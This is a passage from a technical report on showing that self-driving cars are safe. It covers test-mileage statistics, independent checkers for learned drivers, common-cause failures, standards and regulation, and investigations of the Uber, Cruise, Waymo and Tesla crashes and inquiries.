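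Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the drop in failure rate as they fix bugs. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

### What an update does to old evidence

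A firm will probably change its software many times in 273 million miles. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test evidence supports a reliability claim only if it comes from the same version of the software. On this strict view, the firm would have to restart its mileage count after every retraining. Reusing data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because engineers can't explain the models well enough to say what an update left unchanged.

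*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a way to give partial credit to evidence from an earlier context. In its example, a car has driven through 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure, and an assessor wants to know whether it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the most pessimistic assumptions that fit these beliefs, the 1,000 winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones. If the car has also completed 200 summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises the assessor's confidence that it meets the one-in-1,000 target from 84% to 90%.

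In this example the car stays the same and only the season changes. The researchers leave software updates to future work. Being 90% confident that a retrained network is no worse than the old one would be harder to justify than being 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.

Knowledge of the design can also replace some of the road testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that using this knowledge brings substantial advantages if the design gives strong grounds to expect safety before road testing starts. An independent checker is the most obvious source of such grounds, particularly if it stays the same while the network changes.

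### Why two failure rates don't simply multiply

Suppose a car has two separate channels for detecting hazards, each of which misses one hazard in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same hazard once in 100 million times. If a tenth of each channel's misses come from a cause that defeats both, the figure is about one in 100,000, a thousand times worse. In general, if p is each channel's miss rate and β is the share of misses with a common cause,

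P(both miss) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

If two channels each fail with probability p = 1/10,000, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures come from a shared cause that disables both, the chance that both fail independently is less than a thousandth of the chance that a shared cause disables both. Making each channel ten times more reliable then makes the pair only ten times more reliable, not a hundred times, unless engineers also reduce β.

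According to Ars Technica's *Intel’s Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, Mobileye argued that if its separate camera and radar-lidar channels each made a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, the two combined would err less than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or roughly a billion. Engineers need about 90,000 hours without an error to check one channel, while checking the billion-hour claim directly would take 3 billion.

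Mobileye accepted that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but said the mistakes would differ. A camera might miss a car, while lidar might mistake reflections for one. That is a fair point about false detections, but fog can also make lidar miss things, and multiplying the two sensors' miss rates is valid only if their misses are unrelated.

Weather can make the channels more likely to err together even if they share no parts. Suppose heavy rain falls in 1% of driving hours and causes half of each channel's errors, and that the channels err independently within each kind of weather. In rain, each channel errs once every 600 hours, so both err in the same hour once every 360,000 rainy hours. Over all driving, that is once every 36 million hours, 25 times as often as Mobileye's calculation implies. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood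 and Rushby, 2012) gives the general formula, in which the joint failure probability is the product of the two channels' failure probabilities plus a covariance. The covariance is large when the same situations are difficult for both channels.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions but doubted that the sensors would fail independently. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, pointed out that the code that merges the two channels can have its own bugs.

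The best-known test of independence used ordinary software. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers had separately written 27 versions of the same program. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions ran on a million inputs, and each failed on an average of seven in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on no more than about 170 inputs. They failed together on many more, probably because some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence. Littlewood and Rushby note that the experiments still found considerable benefits, on average, from using more than one version.

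Testers can easily overlook shared failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely include no joint failure. Testers who assumed that the versions fail independently would claim about three joint failures per 100 million hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times that.

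### A checker that may have no faults at all

Littlewood and Rushby avoid multiplying two failure rates. They consider a complex channel A, which will certainly fail sometimes, and a channel B so simple that it may contain no faults. They call B "possibly perfect". Here, A is the learned driver and B is the checker.

The system fails only if A fails and B does not catch the failure. A perfect B would catch every one, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about it, which does not change from one moment to the next. A failure by A at a particular junction therefore gives no information about whether B has a fault. The two probabilities multiply after all:

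P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that checker B, if it has a fault, misses every one of A's failures. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers put the chance that B has a fault at one in 100, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most one in 100,000.

The one in 100 is the probability engineers assign to the checker having a fault, not how often it fails. Every car in a fleet runs the same checker, so either all of them have the fault or none do. The bound averages over a 99% chance that the checker catches everything and a 1% chance that it has a fault and may be useless. A regulator may care more about the second case than the average.

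Both channels could also depend on the same wrong assumption, such as how hard the car in front can brake. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with an extra term C, the assessors' estimate of the probability that a fault defeats both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the result above to about two in 100,000. If engineers then made A ten times more reliable and became a hundred times more confident in B, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would stay just above one in 100,000 because C would not change.

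For a checker that watches a driver continuously, the bound on uncaught mistakes is a rate rather than a probability. Suppose a learned driver makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours and the chance that the checker has a fault is one in 1,000. The bound is then one uncaught mistake per million hours. But if 1% of the driver's mistakes come from sensor faults that also blind the checker, one mistake gets through every 100,000 hours for that reason alone. Improving the checker's rules would not reduce that figure.

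### When the checker is itself a network

A network that detects pedestrians will certainly miss some of them, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1 and adding it does not improve the bound. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the condition to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a pedestrian detector is far from quasi-perfect, and an assessor's beliefs about the two channels are still not independent.

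Engineers then have to measure the combination:

P(system fails) = P(driver errs) × P(checker misses the error, given that the driver errs)

Developers need to measure the checker's miss rate on the driver's own mistakes. Its average miss rate can't be used instead, because the driver tends to err in difficult scenes, where the checker may also do worse. To show with 95% confidence that the checker misses fewer than 1% of the driver's mistakes, it must catch all of about 300 representative ones. If the driver makes one mistake every 1,000 hours, collecting them takes 300,000 hours, or about 9 million miles at 30 miles per hour. That is about a thirtieth of the mileage needed to show that a car matches the human death rate, so a learned checker can still reduce the testing needed.

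Testing the checker separately saves less time as the AI driver improves, because the driver makes fewer mistakes to test it on. If the driver makes one mistake every 100,000 hours, collecting 300 mistakes takes 30 million hours. Simulation can supply more, but engineers must show that simulated mistakes resemble real ones. Retraining the driver may also produce new kinds of mistake on which the checker has not been tested. A proof that the checker works for every action the driver could propose would avoid this last problem.

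One recent test suggests that monitors are far from a 99% catch rate. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) evaluates monitors for a driving model that writes out its reasoning and its planned trajectory. Its challenge set contained 91 safe plans and nine unsafe ones. Existing safety monitors that ignored the written reasoning caught zero to four of the nine unsafe plans. With so few cases, a monitor that caught four could have a true catch rate between about 14% and 79%.

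A firm can instead use the split Wan and colleagues recommend, in which ordinary code compares a network's estimates with fixed limits. Engineers can then treat the code as possibly perfect. If the driver uses the same network, they include the network's errors in the term for shared causes. If the checker has its own perception network, they still have to measure how often both networks miss the same pedestrian.

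### Missed hazards and needless interventions

A checker can fail by missing a hazard or by intervening when there is none. Littlewood and Rushby give each kind of failure its own probability and cost:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + G × P₂)

The first half covers missed hazards. F is how often the driver makes a dangerous mistake, P₁ is the probability that the checker has a fault that could make it miss one, M₁ is the rate of misses due to shared parts, and c₁ is the cost of a miss. The second half covers needless interventions. P₂ is the probability that the checker has a fault that could cause them, G is how often they would happen if it did, M₂ is the rate of needless interventions due to shared parts, and c₂ is the cost of one.

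F does not appear in the second half, so a better driver reduces the checker's benefit but not its harm. Suppose that one in 10,000 needless stops injures someone. The checker in the earlier example, which stops the car needlessly once every 28 hours, would then cause one injury every 280,000 hours. If the driver alone would injure someone every 50,000 hours and the checker prevents nearly all of those injuries, it is worth having. If the driver improves to one injury every million hours, the same checker causes more injuries than it prevents.

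A monitor can meet its specification and still fail if the specification is wrong. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had reset the equipment because it was specified to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, and the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

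In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to trigger false alarms.

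Needless interventions are also harder to count than missed ones. Later recordings usually show whether a checker was right to let a plan run, but when it brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how engineers can estimate this from data logged before the intervention, though the estimate depends on their model of other road users.

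In an invented example from Salako and Muhammad, a checker makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two misses. Its accuracy is 99.992%, but if only 100 of those decisions called for intervention, it missed 2% of the hazards. That miss rate can't be calculated from a log that records four errors without their types. They find that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

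### What a proof covers

The KeYmaera X proof described earlier covers the lengthwise rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Engineers can also prove that code implements a rule correctly. Littlewood and Rushby describe tools that generate a monitor from a formal statement of a rule and guarantee that the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the rule is broken.

All these proofs depend on the specification being correct, so Littlewood and Rushby leave some doubt even after formal verification. They give one in 100 to one in 10,000 as a credible range for the probability of imperfection. They also recommend checking properties taken from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe, because faults are often in the component specifications. For a car, this means checking that it can always stop before it reaches anything in its path, rather than that the planner minimised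 its penalties correctly.

Engineers can prove some properties of neural networks too. Take a tiny network that sets a car's braking rate b, in metres per second squared, from the distance d to an obstacle in metres. It has two hidden units, u and w:

u = max(0, 30 − d)

w = max(0, d − 15)

b = 0.4u + 0.2w

Suppose engineers want to prove that the car brakes at 4.5 or harder whenever the obstacle is 10 to 20 metres away. Testing a thousand distances would leave gaps between them, but interval arithmetic covers the whole range. Over these distances u is at least 10 and w is at least 0, so b is at least 0.4 × 10 = 4. This bound is too low because it combines the smallest u with the smallest w, which never occur at the same distance. Splitting the range at 17.5 metres proves the claim. From 10 to 17.5 metres, u is at least 12.5, so b is at least 5. From 17.5 to 20 metres, u is at least 10 and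 w is at least 2.5, so b is at least 4 + 0.5 = 4.5.

Verification tools automate this kind of splitting, and researchers have applied them to small networks such as those for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. In the worst case, the number of pieces doubles with every hidden unit, and driving networks have far more units than those small networks.

Perception also lacks a usable specification. The property above refers to a distance, which is one of the network's inputs. For a network that takes camera images, the property would be "brake whenever there is a pedestrian ahead", and nobody has a formula for which pixel patterns contain a pedestrian. Engineers can prove something narrower, such as that changing every pixel of one image by up to 1% leaves the output the same. That proof covers slight noise in that image but not a pedestrian in an unusual coat. A small learned filter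 that takes only speed, heading and position is therefore a much better candidate for proof than the network that supplies those numbers.

### What standards and regulators require

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics in production cars, and its second edition dates from 2018. As Salako and Muhammad explain, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily someone can control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D (the strictest). The level sets how rigorous and independent the assurance work must be.

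The standard's decomposition rules let engineers divide a level D requirement between redundant parts. They can develop both parts at level B, or one at level D and the other under ordinary quality management. The second option suits a learned driver with a checker, since the network would need no safety level. But the checker would have to meet level D, and engineers would have to show that the two parts are sufficiently independent. Independence would be very hard to show if both parts used the same pedestrian detector. Aircraft guidelines allow a similar trade, and Littlewood and Rushby cite a system that reaches the highest level, A, with a level C main channel and a level A monitor.

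ISO 26262 also requires engineers to specify and verify individual software components. This gives modular systems a practical advantage, because engineers can't easily specify what one layer of a large network should do.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, but a detector can miss a pedestrian while working exactly as designed. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI and gives guidance on arguing that an AI-based part is safe. The American standard UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety case.

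The United Nations is close to adopting binding rules on automated driving. Its vehicle-standards forum approved a regulation, provisionally number 185, on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system. The regulation was not yet in force in early December. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object by late January 2027, six months after governments were notified on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel proposal for a global technical regulation, which would also require simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring after deployment.

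These duties concern evidence and management. A firm with a monolithic network could try to meet them, but it would have to make its safety case without a separate checker. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, which is a different test from matching the human death rate. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that a firm should meet both tests, because human crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, and a car could match the average while taking risks no careful driver would take. They want each firm to state openly where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

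On 15 May 2026, Britain began to allow passenger trials of automated vehicles, with or without a safety driver, through a permit scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. By September no operator had completed the first stage in London, according to The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May*. The government plans to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

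A US rule on automatic emergency braking comes closer to requiring a particular safety function. It will apply to all new light vehicles, and NHTSA estimates that it would prevent 362 deaths once fully phased in. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that the agency postponed the deadline by two years in 2026. The rule sets a standard for how well the car brakes, so a carmaker could meet it with software that uses the same cameras as the driving system.

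## What road records and crash investigations show

Investigators have published second-by-second accounts of two crashes in which self-driving cars hit pedestrians. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco in 2023. Both cars had separate software for perception, prediction and planning, and rules that engineers had written contributed to the harm in both cases.

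### Uber's changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 miles per hour when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road outside a crosswalk. According to a playback of the software's recorded data that Uber gave the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. Braking at less than 2 metres per second squared, roughly as hard as for an ordinary red light, would have stopped the car in time.

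| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
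| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

Each time the label changed, the prediction software discarded her earlier positions. One position gives no speed or direction, so the software often treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber's engineers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing away from a crosswalk.

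The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before responding, so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. The software did not warn the operator during that second. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down. By the end of the delay, braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared could no longer prevent the crash. Uber's design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

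The delay probably mattered less than the earlier mistakes. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared per second. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 miles per hour. Under the limit of 20 that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have hit her at a little over 20 miles per hour. To avoid her, the software needed to act during the preceding four seconds, when it had already detected her.

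The Volvo XC90 also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but the two companies had set it to deactivate whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brake module could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo's system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only a fifth of a second before Uber's software recognised the emergency, but Uber's software then delayed its response.

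Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo has an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, drove a real XC90 at the speed of the crash towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided it or slowed sharply. The two tests are good evidence that a simple, separate braking system can make up for a more complex driving system's mistake. Uber kept Volvo's automatic braking on when it resumed testing in December 2018, after moving its own radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority.

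### Cruise's pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a green light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using reports that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, including an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

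While a woman walked through a robotaxi's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour. Its learned prediction model forecast that she would be out of the way before it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule that requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take other necessary care. A checker with that rule written into it could have limited the car's speed.

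Oncoming traffic then blocked the woman, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The software's forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the planner checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's path. The Nissan struck her and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. She landed about 6.5 metres in front of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The robotaxi sent its first braking command half a second after she landed and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

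Exponent's own figures suggest that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, although Exponent concluded that it might have hit her anyway. When the Nissan struck her, the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 miles per hour and was about 23 metres from where it would hit her. Moderate braking, at 3 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in about 10 metres.

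After the impact, the robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath it, then moved off again a twentieth of a second later. The software had recorded her position inaccurately, so it classified the impact as a side collision. Cruise's engineers had designed the car to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge wrong. The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Cruise's remote staff connected while it was still moving.

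A much simpler check, a malfunction monitor, stopped the car. The woman's body was resisting the car, so one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, and this triggered the monitor to put the car into a mode that made it halt. Without the monitor, the car might have travelled up to 100 feet (30 metres). The monitor did not detect that there was a person under the car. It worked because it relied on wheel speeds and not on the faulty record of her position.

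Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. *ODI Resume* (2025), a case summary by the defects office of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reports that Cruise blamed its "Collision Detection Subsystem" and said the updated software would have kept the car still. The recall covered only the car's behaviour after a collision, not its acceleration towards a pedestrian. The regulator also examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, five of which ended in collisions. It closed the inquiry in January 2025, after Cruise had shut down.

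### What modular logs gave investigators

Modularity helped investigators in both cases. Uber's perception software passed a label for each object to the prediction software, and the car recorded these labels, so the NTSB could trace the Tempe crash to changes in them. Uber could then repair the identified parts and rerun the scene in simulation. Software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

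The same interface had also helped cause the crash. A network that passed on no label could not have discarded her history when the label changed, though it might still not have braked. Readable outputs also don't explain why a learned component produced them. Exponent could report what Cruise's prediction model forecast for the woman, but the heavily redacted public version of its analysis does not explain why the model was so confident.

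Exponent found no hardware or software fault that caused the crash, and it declined to name a single root cause for the whole sequence. The collision detector, the map and the pull-over rule combined to cause the dragging. Testing each part separately could easily have missed that combination.

Logs also help only the people who can see them. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day, but the staff at the briefings did not point it out. They tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California's vehicle regulator says it learned of the dragging from another agency.

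### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of any fleet in this report. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
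|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives. There were only three serious crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The table counts crashes regardless of fault, and the small improvement in rear-end crashes may partly reflect other drivers running into Waymo's cars.

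Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports and checks serious injuries against police records. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same counties, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the row on any reported injury, it adjusts for the 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to police. It does not make this adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons are probably a little unfair to Waymo.

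Other choices favour the company. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when another driver swerves to avoid it and hits a wall, because police data would not count its car as involved either. The data also do not allow an adjustment for the time of day. But these weaknesses would have to be very large to reverse the result. If sober, attentive drivers in new cars had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, Waymo's reduction compared with them would still be about 90%.

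Some independent checks exist, but they are limited. Anonymous reviewers at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* examined the papers behind the method. The latest of these papers covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. Waymo also publishes its mileage and crash lists so that outsiders can repeat the calculations. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison of insurance claims that includes human drivers in the newest cars. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

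Crash counts also miss illegal driving that hurts nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo's validation layer is supposed to test every trajectory against traffic law, so both the layer and the system that proposed the trajectories failed. The layer may have lacked the right rule, which engineers would fix by writing one. Or the car may not have recognised that the bus was letting children off, in which case they would need to improve its perception.

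### Tesla's open inquiries

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Teslas that had driven through red lights or on the wrong side of the road with Full Self-Driving engaged. The inquiry covers about 2.9 million vehicles, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025). It began with 58 reported incidents, some of which caused injuries. By December there were 62, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026). Regulators say many of the drivers in these crashes got no warning before the car behaved erratically.

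In a letter to Tesla that month, NHTSA (2025) said it would assess whether the software detects traffic signals, signs and lane markings accurately and responds to them properly. It gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer. Investigators could easily distinguish detection from response in the Uber log. With Tesla's network, they may have to rerun recorded scenes and rely on its side outputs, which are weaker evidence.

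The inquiry was still open in March, when Electrek counted three concurrent federal investigations of Full Self-Driving. One of the others concerns sun glare, fog and airborne dust. It began in October 2024 with four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. It had grown to nine crashes, with six more under examination, when the regulator raised it to an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the system did not detect poor visibility or warn drivers until just before impact. In several cases it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla said a software update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes.

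This looks more like a problem with sensors than with using a single network, since a modular system with the same cameras would also lose track of the car in front.

The third investigation concerns Tesla's crash reporting, and a death in New Jersey shows why reporting matters. On 6 July 2025 a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed the 82-year-old driver of another car. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla had marked its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and blacked out other fields. The public record doesn't establish whether the car was using Full Self-Driving or Tesla's older Autopilot, so the crash is not evidence for or against end-to-end driving. Tesla holds the car's data, and police were still investigating in September 2026.

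Tesla also advertises Full Self-Driving as far safer than human drivers. In a June letter to the regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind such claims "weak and misleading". Markey is a long-standing critic of Tesla, but he also blames gaps in the regulator's own data in the letter, and these gaps make Tesla's figures harder to check.

On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that the petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles, a mix of Model Ys and Cybercabs. The evidence consisted of three videos, and NHTSA had yet to decide whether to grant the petition and investigate. A school-zone limit is easy to write as a rule, but it is rare in recordings of ordinary driving because it often applies only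 at certain hours or while lights flash.

The petition's file lists no crashes or injuries, but it covers only the speeding complaint, not the robotaxi fleet's full crash record. Calculating a meaningful crash rate would require mileage for each city and a full list of crashes, as Waymo provides. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Against that benchmark, Tesla's robotaxis would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that they do better than human drivers. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take nearly five months to cover that distance.

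### Why these records cannot rank the designs

Waymo's record is not enough to conclude that a separate checker makes cars safer, because Waymo and Tesla differ in nearly everything else that affects crashes.

| | Waymo | Tesla, supervised | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras | Cameras |
| Human supervision | Nobody at the wheel | A driver who must watch the road | No safety monitor in some Austin cars |
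| Area | Mapped parts of five metropolitan areas | Wherever customers drive | Limited service areas |
| Scale | 271.3 million miles by June 2026 | About 10.8 billion miles by June 2026 | About 1,000 cars in October 2026 |

Location alone can reverse a ranking of driving systems by crash rate. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A system that halved the San Francisco rate would still have about 70% more injury crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix. Waymo can adjust for this because it knows where its cars drove each mile. A fair comparison with Tesla would need the same information from Tesla.

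The effects of sensors are just as hard to separate from those of software. Waymo told Axios that its models could perceive their surroundings far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing. If that is right, Waymo would keep some of its advantage even after replacing all its software with one network. Waymo also uses detailed maps, which help most when visibility is poor and which a single network could use too.

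Human supervision also hides the software's mistakes, because a driver who brakes in time for a red light may never report the error. The December count of 62 incidents works out to about one per 170 million miles of Tesla's supervised driving. That is not a credible rate of traffic violations, since Tesla's own safety drivers intervened at one stop sign in 14 during its European tests. Waymo's cars have no one at the wheel, and the company must report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, however slight.

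Regulators' files are better evidence that a type of failure exists than of how common it is. They show that both kinds of system have broken traffic law. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses despite a separate checker, and Tesla's learned driver ran red lights. Tesla's cars had also rolled through stop signs under hand-written code, which led to the 2022 recall. The Uber and Cruise crashes do not establish that modular systems are more dangerous. Uber's software was experimental, Cruise's is no longer in use, and investigators could describe what went wrong inside both in unusual detail.

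### The same car with its checker silent

A fair test would vary only whether the checker can overrule the learned driver. A firm could use one fleet, with the same software, sensors, maps and streets throughout and a trained safety driver in every car. The firm would turn on the checker's override on randomly chosen days. On the other days, the checker would only record the trajectories it would have rejected, leaving the safety driver to step in.

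Serious crashes are too rare to test the checker by comparing miles driven with it on and off. Waymo had three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. If switching off the checker doubled that rate, Waymo would need about two billion miles in each mode to have a good chance of detecting the change. Rejected trajectories are much more common. Suppose the fleet drives a million miles in silent mode, with the checker recording its rejections but not acting on them. Suppose also that reviewers find 100 moments when the learned driver's plan would have led to a crash, and that the checker flagged 90 of them, along with 60 safe plans. It would have caught 90% of the dangerous plans, with a margin of error from about 82% to 95%, and braked needlessly about once every 17,000 miles.

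The reviewers would have to work from recordings and simulations without knowing which plans the checker had flagged. They would also need to search beyond the moments when the safety driver took over, because the count would otherwise leave out any pedestrian whom both the driver and the checker missed.

The days with the checker active would test the fallback. In silent mode, a rejection counts as a success if the learned driver's plan was dangerous, but the car never carries out the alternative. Cruise's pull-over would also have looked sensible if the car had only planned it. The firm should therefore also publish how often the fallback created a new danger, such as a stop in front of a lorry.

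Operators of driverless fleets could publish part of this now, without switching anything off, by reporting how many trajectories the checker rejects per million miles and what share of those rejections reviewers judged correct. Waymo's downloadable safety data cover mileage, crashes, locations and comparisons with human drivers, but not what its validation layer does.

Uber carried out a small version of such a test after the Tempe crash. It shortened the one-second braking delay in steps, then removed it, and reported no increase in hard stops caused by false alarms. By then its cars were driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour, so the result is weak evidence about a car traveling at 45.

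## What other safety-critical industries have found

Process plants, railways and aircraft have separated control from protection for decades. One system runs the machine, and a simpler one intervenes when the machine nears a limit. These industries' records show which failures the separation prevents, which it doesn't, and what happened when engineers added learned models.

### A petrol tank with two level sensors

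Suppose a pipeline is filling a storage tank with petrol. The plant's ordinary control system reads a level gauge and closes the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full. If the gauge sticks, the valve stays open. A second system, used only to stop the flow, therefore has its own level switch higher up the tank, its own logic and its own valve.

The standard for process plants, IEC 61511, calls this a safety instrumented system. According to the 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, plants normally separate it from the ordinary control system to reduce common-cause failures and systematic failures, such as a programming mistake present in every copy of a part. The association wrote its guidance for buyers of integrated products, which combine the two systems and can undermine the separation.

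The switch may wait years before the plant needs it, so it can break without anyone noticing. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that engineers rate such a system by its probability of failure on demand. If hidden faults appear at a rate of λ a year and engineers test the switch every T years, then

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

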